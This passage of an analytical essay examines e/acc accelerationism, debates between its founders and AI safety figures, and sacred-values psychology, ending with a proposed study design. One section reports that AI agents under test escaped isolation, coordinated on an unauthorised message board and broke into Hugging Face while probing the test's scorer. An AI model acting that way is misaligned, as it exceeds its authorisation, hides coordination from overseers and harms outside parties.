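Verdon's fear of tyranny is more convincing. In the future he described to Hsu, a world government takes over the top laboratories, bans AI for everyone else and uses a singleton to manipulate the public into agreeing with whatever it does. He said he'd rather die than let that happen. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. A government with loyal machines might not need them. Such a tyranny could permanently disempower most people, so Verdon is making a catastrophe claim of his own.

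Hsu argued that controlling AI would require a world government, because if even Singapore kept building, it would win. Verdon added that the authorities would have to police "every person in a basement". Critics can answer that leading AI companies need giant data centres and chips that few factories can make, so a rule could cover those and ignore basements. Verdon's side can reasonably reply that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability tends to fall as methods improve, so the rule would have to become stricter over time. Controls on large data centres might keep the technology rare for some years, but they wouldn't do so for ever.

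### Can anyone stop it?

In practice, the founders' claim that progress is inevitable means that if one country stops, another will carry on. Greer tested this in the "Pause Debate" chapter by asking Verdon whether, if the United States paused work on the most advanced AI, he would want China to keep going or pause as well.

Verdon predicted that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because they had too much to gain. He then objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which he said have no use except destruction, and moved on to the right to own computing power. He didn't answer the question of whether he would want China to pause if it really would.

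History gives his prediction some support. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a vast programme to make them. But that treaty had no inspections. In 1987 the Americans and the Soviets agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector can't easily tell what a chip is computing. Whether a pause could work depends largely on whether engineers can solve that problem.

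E/acc's complaint that governments held back nuclear power for decades also makes it harder to argue that nobody can stop progress, because it implies that governments can delay a useful technology. Supporters could reply that governments always lose in the long run, but a delay of decades might be all that AI safety researchers need.

Something can be both unstoppable and deadly. If AI were likely to kill us, being unable to stop it would be terrible news.

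### Anxiety and ambition

When Hsu asked about the frightened party guest, Verdon first joked that he asks such people whether they have an anxiety disorder. Hsu said that most of them do, and Verdon agreed. He had told Grimes that the "doomer mind virus" made some people depressed or even suicidal, and that ridicule could help calm them down. In the conversation with Andreessen that diyhpl.us transcribed, he said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and come out nihilists, and that thinking about where life came from and where it's going had pulled him out of one.

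Andreessen gives a historical version of this answer. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that every important new technology that improves people's lives sets off a "ginned-up moral panic," and that AI is only the latest. This argument deserves some weight, and it is better than the joke about anxiety. Critics once warned about the dangers of novels and bicycles, and a long record of false alarms makes any new alarm less credible.

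But some of the alarms were justified, such as doctors' warnings in the 1920s that adding lead to petrol would poison people. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Liron Shapira debated the movement's founders in September 2023. In Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), he says they treat AI doom as an "illegal exception" to the rule that faster technology is always best. He's an opponent, so they might put it differently. But we can't use a rule based on past technologies to determine whether one that may become smarter than its makers is an exception.

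Amjad made the accusation about power to Grimes, saying that companies would use talk of danger to "pull the ladder up" by getting governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It's reasonable to be suspicious of a company that asks for regulation of its own industry, but the suspicion applies just as much to adherents, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and Verdon designs AI chips. The accusation also doesn't explain why academics with no product to sell give similar warnings.

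By 2026 Verdon had softened this charge. When Hsu said that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed about "most" of them and described Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a good person. He mainly worries that less honest people will take control of what well-meaning people build. That is a sensible fear, and many people who warn about AI share it.

### If machines replace us

Verdon says he's at peace with every path minds might take, whether they stay biological, merge with machines or have no tie to humans. The founders' *Notes* justify this attitude by arguing that human intelligence would never have emerged if each of our ancestor species had been scared of new branches that split off from it.

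This is a good reason not to assume that humans must be the final form of intelligence. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and many hope their children will surpass them. But children don't usually kill their parents to make room, and claims of catastrophe are about people alive now. An early human about to starve because a cleverer species had moved into the valley would have had good reason to object, even if the newcomers' descendants went on to write symphonies.

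Hsu raised the objection in the Manifold interview, describing people for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood, and explained their wish to preserve humanity as a product of genes and ideas that copy themselves into the future. He then advised stepping outside the game and looking at it as a whole. He didn't explain why someone who would lose everything should judge it from outside.

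The speakers in the Moment of Zen debate also discussed whether we are now in the position of the Neanderthals. Most people outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so by Verdon's measure, which counts the information that survives, Neanderthals haven't entirely disappeared. Few of us would accept a similar fate for our own families just because a machine would keep 2% of what we were.

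Grimes told the founders that she used to feel much as they do. Before she had children, she thought it didn't matter if people died as long as something conscious carried on. Now, she said, "I want to fight for humans," most of whom don't know what AI developers are doing and haven't consented to it. Many of e/acc's supporters joined for cheap energy and longer lives, so they probably agree with her and take no comfort in the claim that the process will continue without humans.

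### The debates with Labenz and Leahy

The founders have defended these answers against well-prepared opponents, including Nathan Labenz, an AI podcaster, whom they debated on the Moment of Zen episode of March 11, 2023. According to the episode's chapter list, the discussion lasted more than two hours, and an 18-minute segment called "The case for AI safety" began 66 minutes in. Other segments covered the costs of emphasising downsides, "Why AI safety is the wrong frame" and "Equanimity amidst the singularity". Most of these topics concern how to think and feel about the danger, and only a few concern how large it is.

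The next day, recalling the podcast, Bayeslord told Grimes there was "nothing wrong with doing alignment work", meaning work that gets AI to do what people want, because a good tool should be predictable. He praised Anthropic's efforts to understand what goes on inside its models. But he opposed people using the language of safety to gain power, and measures such as requiring a licence to use an advanced chip. Verdon agreed that "of course" he wanted AI aligned. Adherents who take this modest position accept that AI could go wrong but dispute who should fix it.

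Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was more direct. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lasted about three hours and began with whether any technology should be banned. One viewer, who considers himself closer to e/acc in practice, was listening for good arguments against rapid AI development. He writes in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* that he found the first hour "insufferable" because Verdon kept avoiding fairly simple questions. He says Verdon eventually conceded that banning some technologies might be right.

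Verdon concedes that a technology could be too dangerous to build, so he can't defend AI just by defending progress. He has to show that AI isn't one of those technologies. The pair also discussed a hypothetical method for triggering false vacuum collapse, an event in which empty space would drop to a lower energy and destroy everything in its path. If such a method existed, giving it to everyone would be the worst possible policy, because a single user could trigger the collapse. So whether spreading AI makes us safer depends on whether defenders can stop a single attacker.

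In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works. He thought Verdon asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. Verdon admitted during the debate that energy and growth weren't the only things he valued for their own sake. But Mowshowitz complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones. Wanting only to keep some freedom to experiment is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody should slow AI down.

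Afterwards, Verdon accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Leahy had argued that societies limit competition and that the state backs those limits with force, as it does laws against theft. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had phrased this badly and that Verdon had responded well at the time. Verdon's later accusation shifted the argument from regulation to whether Leahy was dangerous.

### After the Hugging Face attack

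Hsu recorded the Manifold interview in about June 2026, shortly before some of the most relevant evidence appeared. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

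So machines that Verdon would call stateless can leave one another notes and act on them together. The hundreds of agents didn't restrain one another either, although he could fairly reply that they all belonged to one company and he wants AIs with different owners. He could also call the attack a case of hyperstition, since it happened because OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities. But METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. An ordinary goal was enough to lead them to break into another company's computers, without a wish to survive or a story about a robot uprising.

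Mowshowitz discussed OpenAI's failures in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of Labenz's podcast Cognitive Revolution. He weighed the dangers of one dominant AI against those of many, and argued that modest caution may not be enough in either case. A critic of e/acc can therefore agree with Verdon that one dominant AI would be dangerous without accepting that competition solves the problem.

There were also calls that year for slower development, including a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Elon Musk responded "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Months earlier, Verdon had praised Musk's plans for SpaceX as e/acc gospel. Musk had already signed the pause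 letter in 2023, so his position wasn't entirely new, but his reply shows that someone can share e/acc's ambitions in space and still want AI to slow down.

It isn't clear whether these events changed any committed adherents' minds. Verdon's move away from pure decentralisation came before them. Even then, he wanted no AI regulation until people "figure out" how the technology "truly works", while his opponents want to slow AI down because people don't yet understand it.

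## Does a cosmic purpose make risk arguments feel like heresy?

Perhaps accelerationists are offended by warnings of catastrophe, and the two sides aren't arguing about odds. Someone who merely finds a forecast improbable may ask to see the data. Accelerationists may instead react like a mother offered $50,000 for her son, who doesn't haggle over the price and thinks worse of whoever made the offer.

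According to the heresy hypothesis, some accelerationists treat acceleration as sacred, so they reject claims that AI could cause a catastrophe as wrong even to consider, not merely as improbable. This is a claim about psychology, so it could be true whether or not AI is dangerous.

### What makes a value sacred?

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to trade it against ordinary goods such as money. Such a value needn't involve a god; the paper's examples include a fundamentalist's faith, a liberal's belief in racial equality and a radical libertarian's commitment to individual freedom. They predicted that people would be outraged at anyone who weighed a sacred value against an ordinary one, and that people who merely thought about doing so would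 feel tainted and try to reaffirm their loyalty.

For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged routine deals, such as paying a cleaner, and "taboo trade-offs", which put a price on things many people consider sacred, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. The students could also offer to campaign against an imaginary law that would let people sell adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign if they had just read the taboo deals, scoring about 5.6, compared with 4.4 otherwise.

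The libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals. In their written comments, they saved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who justify regulation by inventing harms to third parties. There were only 12 of them, but their politics are close to those of many people in e/acc.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Tetlock and colleagues call this second choice a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. In the money version, people were most outraged if Robert thought for a long time and then chose the hospital (5.71), and least outraged if he quickly saved the boy (1.51). Even when he saved the boy, thinking for a long time raised outrage to 3.43.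 When he had to choose between two boys, people thought better of him if he took his time.

Two further experiments used risk statistics that an insurer could use to set premiums. Liberals accepted such figures until they learned that using them would mean charging black neighbourhoods more. They then said it would be wrong to use the figures even if they were true, though they weren't especially inclined to dispute them.

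The experiment closest to e/acc's case tested what Tetlock and colleagues call heretical counterfactuals. They asked 225 students to judge "what if" statements. Some students judged statements about the life of Christ, such as that Jesus would have developed a very different personality if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary. A control group judged similar statements about ordinary people. Christian fundamentalists resisted the statements about Christ more than moderate believers did, 7.4 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale. Their outrage averaged 5.40, compared with 3.31 for fundamentalists who judged the statements about ordinary people. One fundamentalist said that God would not have sent his Son in a "careless or casual way" that left success to chance.

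The measure of resistance combined how hard people found it to imagine the event and to accept the consequence. So the fundamentalists expressed their objection partly as a judgement of plausibility, whereas the liberals in the insurance studies accepted the numbers but refused to use them. This makes the heresy hypothesis difficult to test from what people say, because an accelerationist who calls AI doom improbable may be sincere and still have reached that view because the idea offends him.

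### Do sacred values ever bend?

These experiments measured what students said they felt or would do, and people's actual choices are often less absolute. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often relent when someone redescribes a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. For example, many soften their opposition to organ sales when they learn that the sales would save lives and that poor people would get help buying organs.

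Other researchers have since looked for sacred values outside students' answers to stories. In surveys reported in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about hypothetical peace deals. People who regarded the disputed land or rights as sacred became more hostile to a deal when it included extra money, but less hostile when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered people real money to sign statements that contradicted their values. Values that people refused to sell were associated with more activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to recalling rules. This fits the idea that people treat sacred values as rules instead of weighing gains and losses, but the scans are only suggestive because those regions also do other things.

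*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes an experiment with 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. The researchers told them how willing others in their community were to fight and die for various values. When the others were less willing, the supporters felt more outrage over sacred values than over the rest, but they lowered their own willingness by about as much for both. So outrage at a challenge doesn't prove that someone's view is fixed, and friends may be able to change it even when argument can't.

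### What would count as heresy?

The closest parallel in e/acc to the statements about Christ would be the suggestion that one careless company could wreck a process that has run for billions of years. Someone who thinks progress is inevitable might find this as insulting as the idea that Joseph's doubts could have derailed Christianity.

Thermodynamic teleology is compatible with human extinction, as long as machines keep capturing energy. A strict believer therefore has no doctrinal reason to take offence at a prediction that AI will replace us. It would be heresy, however, to say that AI will destroy itself along with everyone else, or that civilisation should slow down. If the belief does make risk arguments feel like heresy, strict believers should be angrier at people who propose a pause than at people like Nick Land, who expects humanity to end and welcomes what follows. The founders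 are friendly to Land's ideas, although they might simply like his economics.

If the hypothesis is right, committed adherents would also refuse to say how likely a catastrophe is, or how large a chance of one they would accept. They would condemn people for raising the question, attack members who waver, and hold the same view whatever happens. Someone who merely thinks disaster is improbable would give a low probability, argue with critics, and revise the estimate after a surprise.

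### Do adherents refuse to weigh the odds?

When Hsu suggested trading some variety for safety, Verdon replied, "you can't make that trade", which sounds like the mother's answer. But he backed his reply with a claim about where breakthroughs come from, and that claim is open to argument.

The founders' use of hyperstition is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because if merely imagining a disaster is harmful, so is working out its odds. Tetlock's participants seem to have felt something similar, since reading a list of taboo deals made them want to prove their loyalty. But Verdon often ignores his own advice, and he objects to thoughts of disaster because of their supposed effects, while the fundamentalists found the thoughts they rejected disrespectful.

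People can avoid the subject of AI risk just because it frightens them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study about how people understand AI, a man called Sergio says words like "catastrophic" alarm him so much that they make him "switch off completely". Nothing suggests that he holds progress sacred. The researchers also found that people who discussed moral questions about AI tended to stress its benefits or its risks but not both, so one-sidedness isn't unique to e/acc.

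### "A form of murder"

The best evidence of moral condemnation comes from Andreessen's manifesto. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). According to 404 Media, he and e/acc's leaders both describe a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". The label condemns people regardless of how much slower they want development to go, or for how long.

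Another article in Fortune (2023) called this a straw man, since hardly anyone was seriously asking for slower AI in science and medicine. That is partly fair, because most people who warn of catastrophe worry about general-purpose systems, not programs that read X-rays. But Andreessen could answer that general-purpose systems may be the ones that find cures.

His argument is about deaths and doesn't mention entropy. It presents what Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, with lives on both sides. Critics often accuse accelerationists of risking lives for money, which is a taboo trade-off. With the murder comparison, he accuses the critics of causing deaths.

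But when either choice could lead to deaths, the odds matter. About 55 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a one-year pause would lead to 55 million deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who wanted to minimise deaths would want to know whether a pause could do that. Andreessen rules out "any" deceleration without considering that question, which is the part of the passage that best fits the hypothesis.

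His manifesto contains evidence against it too. He includes existential risk in a list of ideas that he blames for demoralising society, but he also writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published a critical reply to the manifesto, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Tetlock and colleagues counted a wish to cut off contact as part of moral outrage, though people block one another on social media for many reasons.

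Andreessen's case also shows that a person can condemn slower AI in the strongest terms without relying on a thermodynamic purpose. He wants growth for people's sake, which could explain why he treats acceleration as sacred, if he does.

### Waverers, debates and d/acc

There is little public evidence that e/acc polices its members' views. Verdon has conceded that banning some technologies might be right, and bayeslord has defended alignment work, and neither faced any obvious penalty. Perhaps a newcomer would lose friends for voicing doubts that founders can voice safely, and private pressure would be hard to see from outside. But e/acc welcomes offshoots of itself, so it is not very strict about doctrine.

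Verdon has also debated opponents repeatedly since 2023. In the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he discussed AI with Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), they considered whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress, and who will benefit from it.

Buterin supports d/acc, which he set out in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is hard to hack. He compares the aim to living among mountains instead of on the open steppe. Mountains make conquest difficult, so people there can live in peace without submitting to a ruler.

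Buterin shares e/acc's enthusiasm for technology and its fear of concentrated power, but he takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. People in both the accelerationist and AI safety camps found his essay broadly reasonable, which suggests that accelerationists don't regard that concern as heresy. His case is weaker evidence of what a believer in a thermodynamic purpose can accept, because he doesn't claim to be one.

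A willingness to debate is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because people may debate heretics to convert them. In 1263 the King of Aragon had the rabbi Nahmanides debate a Christian friar in Barcelona, though the friar's side thought Judaism was in error. A podcast also brings publicity. This one belongs to Andreessen's firm, and the podcast's host has recorded another episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

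Verdon's concessions are better evidence than his appearances of whether he treats acceleration as sacred, since a person defending a sacred value shouldn't admit exceptions to it. His talk of balancing central and local control also suggests he can trade some freedom to accelerate for something else. But he hasn't yet accepted any actual AI regulation, so the trade remains theoretical.

It's harder to tell whether evidence would change his mind. Hyperstition lets him count almost any accident in AI safety research as support for his view, because the researchers were thinking about danger when it happened. Some of his opponents can also fit any result to their view. If an AI behaves badly, they can call it a warning, and if it behaves well, they can say it's hiding its intentions. People can keep believing a theory like this without treating it as sacred, because no result counts against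 it.

### Goertzel and LeCun

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is a better test of whether cosmic belief prevents doubt. He wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, partly from ideas he had worked out with Giulio Prisco. He wants to build AGI quickly and expects it by 2029, with superintelligence following within months. He also thinks beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself.

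In the debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, published in May 2026, Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence might very probably become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty". He then admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this but hadn't "quite managed to yet". He has a cosmic vision, about twenty years of public commitment and a business that depends on AI, yet he could still say that the most comforting argument for his position had not yet persuaded him.

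Goertzel was less generous about his opponents' ideas. When Shapira raised the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading". When Shapira pointed out that one agent's success can rule out another's, Goertzel called that a "childish" way to look at the universe. "Dishonest" is a moral charge, and it is odd to make it against a thesis that his own doubt seems to support. But he had been arguing with these people since the 2000s, so his rudeness may come from the long argument rather than from a sense that they were attacking something sacred.

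Yann LeCun has no known belief in a cosmic purpose, yet he dismisses the argument that AI could threaten humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build machines to obey limits.

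If a person without a cosmic belief is as scornful as Verdon, Verdon's scorn is weak evidence that his belief causes it. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, so the comparison doesn't rule out money as a cause. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are a better comparison because they neither sold AI nor appealed to a cosmic purpose. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argued that society will take decades to absorb AI, as it did electricity, and rejected drastic controls.

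### Four other explanations

Financial interest is the most obvious alternative explanation. Rules that slowed AI could cost Andreessen and Verdon a lot of money. People rarely experience this kind of interest as greed, and an investor who hears every day what AI will do for medicine may sincerely come to think that delay is cruel. But money doesn't explain much about why an ordinary user who owns no AI shares adds "e/acc" to his profile.

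Distrust of government fits more of the record than belief in a cosmic purpose does. Verdon's most absolute statement is about government, not energy or the thermodynamic god: he said he would rather die than let a world government take control of AI. If anything in e/acc is a sacred value, freedom from central control is the best candidate. Tetlock and colleagues listed individual freedom as a sacred value for radical libertarians, and the 12 in their experiment were calm about selling votes but angry at regulators.

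This would also explain why the founders react so differently to Buterin and to people who want to license chips. Buterin talks about catastrophe, but most of his remedies don't need a strong state. An accelerationist who objected to catastrophe claims themselves would reject both Buterin and the people who want licensing.

Group loyalty probably matters too, especially online. Denouncing decels is easy and shows friends which side you're on. The study of Al Qaeda sympathisers suggests that a community can shift what its members say about even their most sacred values, so a follower of e/acc might soften quickly if the people he admires did. Elon Musk's support in September 2026 for slowing AI was a chance to test this, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

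The remaining explanation is that people honestly disagree about the odds, and they can disagree enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss the risk for eight weeks. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics, and ended at 20% and 0.12%.

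These people had agreed to listen, yet their numerical estimates still differed more than a hundredfold at the end. Much of the gap seemed to come from broad expectations about how quickly the world changes, which no single piece of evidence could settle. So an accelerationist whose opinion doesn't change during a three-hour debate isn't necessarily treating it as sacred.

### What surveys have found about moralised views of AI

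Recent research shows that some people have moral attitudes to AI that evidence wouldn't change, but it has focused on people who dislike AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies. The team first measured moral language in American news headlines, and found about as much in headlines on AI as in headlines on vaccines and genetically modified food. According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, and moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

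They then asked representative samples of Americans about uses such as art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said their view wouldn't change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Even so, they usually gave practical reasons for opposing AI.

In the last study, the team invited people back 75 or 573 days later to do a task that AI could help with. Each increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in a person's earlier moralisation score was associated with 42% less use of AI. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up a real advantage. But some may have avoided AI because they were unused to it, and their answers about AI that "proved safe" may partly reflect disbelief that anyone could prove it safe.

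None of this tests the heresy hypothesis directly. A person can find AI art disgusting without believing that AI will kill everyone, and the studies didn't ask supporters whether they would still support AI if it were proven dangerous. The studies do give researchers a question to ask accelerationists. They also give e/acc a fair point, since some opposition to AI does ignore consequences.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, distinguishes people who object on principle to machines that make life-and-death decisions from people who object only as long as they expect bad results. Both kinds of people can give the same answer to "Do you support this?" An accelerationist can likewise oppose a pause on principle or because he thinks it wouldn't work, and it takes further questions to find out which.

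### A motive doesn't refute a belief

Even if a good study found that believers in a thermodynamic purpose treat claims of catastrophe as heresy, that would not show that the claims are true. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, which Lemaître's critics came close to committing when his cosmology reminded them of Genesis.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word. If a drug company pays a doctor, patients have a reason to discount her recommendation, but they can still look at the trial results. Similarly, Verdon's confidence that AI is safe should count for less if he couldn't bear to believe otherwise. But the strength of his argument that many competing AIs would restrain one another doesn't depend on why he makes it.

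In an essay for fellow psychologist Michael Inzlicht's newsletter, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a moralised stance on AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things. Most people would still oppose slavery if someone proved it profitable, and they're right. But refusing to weigh consequences is a worse guide when people disagree about what the consequences will be.

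This applies equally to people who find meaning in preventing an AI catastrophe, for whom humanity's survival may be sacred. The same theory predicts that some of them will refuse to count the deaths a delay might cause, condemn anyone who works at an AI company, shun friends who become less worried, and give no weight to each new model that proves harmless. If they do, their warnings are weaker as testimony, but their arguments still need an answer.

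Some of them do weigh odds. Shapira asks his guests for their "P(Doom)", the probability they assign to AI ending in catastrophe, and calls it the most important question of the debate. But giving a high number can become a way to show loyalty as easily as refusing to give one, so it helps to ask what would lower the estimate.

### A study that could decide the question

A good test would include people who use the e/acc label, people who work on AI safety and technologists who belong to neither group. It would measure how strongly each person believes that the universe has a direction we ought to serve, along with their investments, their trust in government and their estimate of the danger from AI.

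Everyone would then read about the director of an AI laboratory who considers delaying a new model because it might cause a catastrophe. The researchers would randomly vary the chance of disaster, how long she thinks about it, what she decides and whether the delay would be her own choice or a government order. Some participants would instead read about the director of a chemical plant, just as some of Tetlock's participants judged statements about ordinary people. The explanations predict different patterns of anger:

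| Explanation | What should affect people's anger most |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is sacred | How long she considers a delay, even if she decides against it |
| Distrust of government | Whether the government orders the delay |
| Financial interest | How much the participant could lose |
| Group loyalty | What prominent accelerationists say about her |
| Honest disagreement | The chance of disaster given in the story |

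To test group loyalty, the researchers would also have to show some participants a comment on the director from an accelerationist they admire. The heresy hypothesis would pass only if people who believe more strongly in a cosmic purpose got angrier the longer the director deliberated, and the stated chance of disaster made little difference to them. That pattern should also be much weaker in the story about the chemical plant, and among technologists who want fast AI for ordinary reasons.

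The main difficulty would be finding enough believers. The study would compare quick and slow deliberation in believers and non-believers. For an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (0.4 standard deviations) between the two groups' reactions, the researchers would need about 200 people in each of the four combinations, including 400 believers. There may not be 400 people who are convinced of a thermodynamic purpose and willing to fill in a questionnaire.

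A cheaper study could follow fewer people for longer. Researchers would ask accelerationists and AI safety workers to write down which events over the next year would change their estimate of the danger, and by how much. When one of those events occurred, such as another attack by AI agents on an outside company, the researchers would ask for their estimates again. Anyone who had named that event but didn't change their estimate at all would need to explain why, whichever side they were on.
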